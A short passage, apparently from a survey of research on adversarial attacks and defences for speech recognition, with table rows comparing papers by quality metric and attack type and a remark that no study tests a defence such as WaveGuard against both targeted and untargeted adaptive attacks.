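| Pizarro and colleagues | measured segmental SNR | none, full | error rate | targeted |
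| *Beyond Waveform Robustness* | predicted quality, listeners | none | error rate | untargeted, including silencing |

None of the four papers tests a defence against both targeted and untargeted adaptive attacks. WaveGuard's lower accuracy on universal perturbations suggests that a defence that compares transcripts may do worse against untargeted attacks, but WaveGuard's adaptive tests did not include them.
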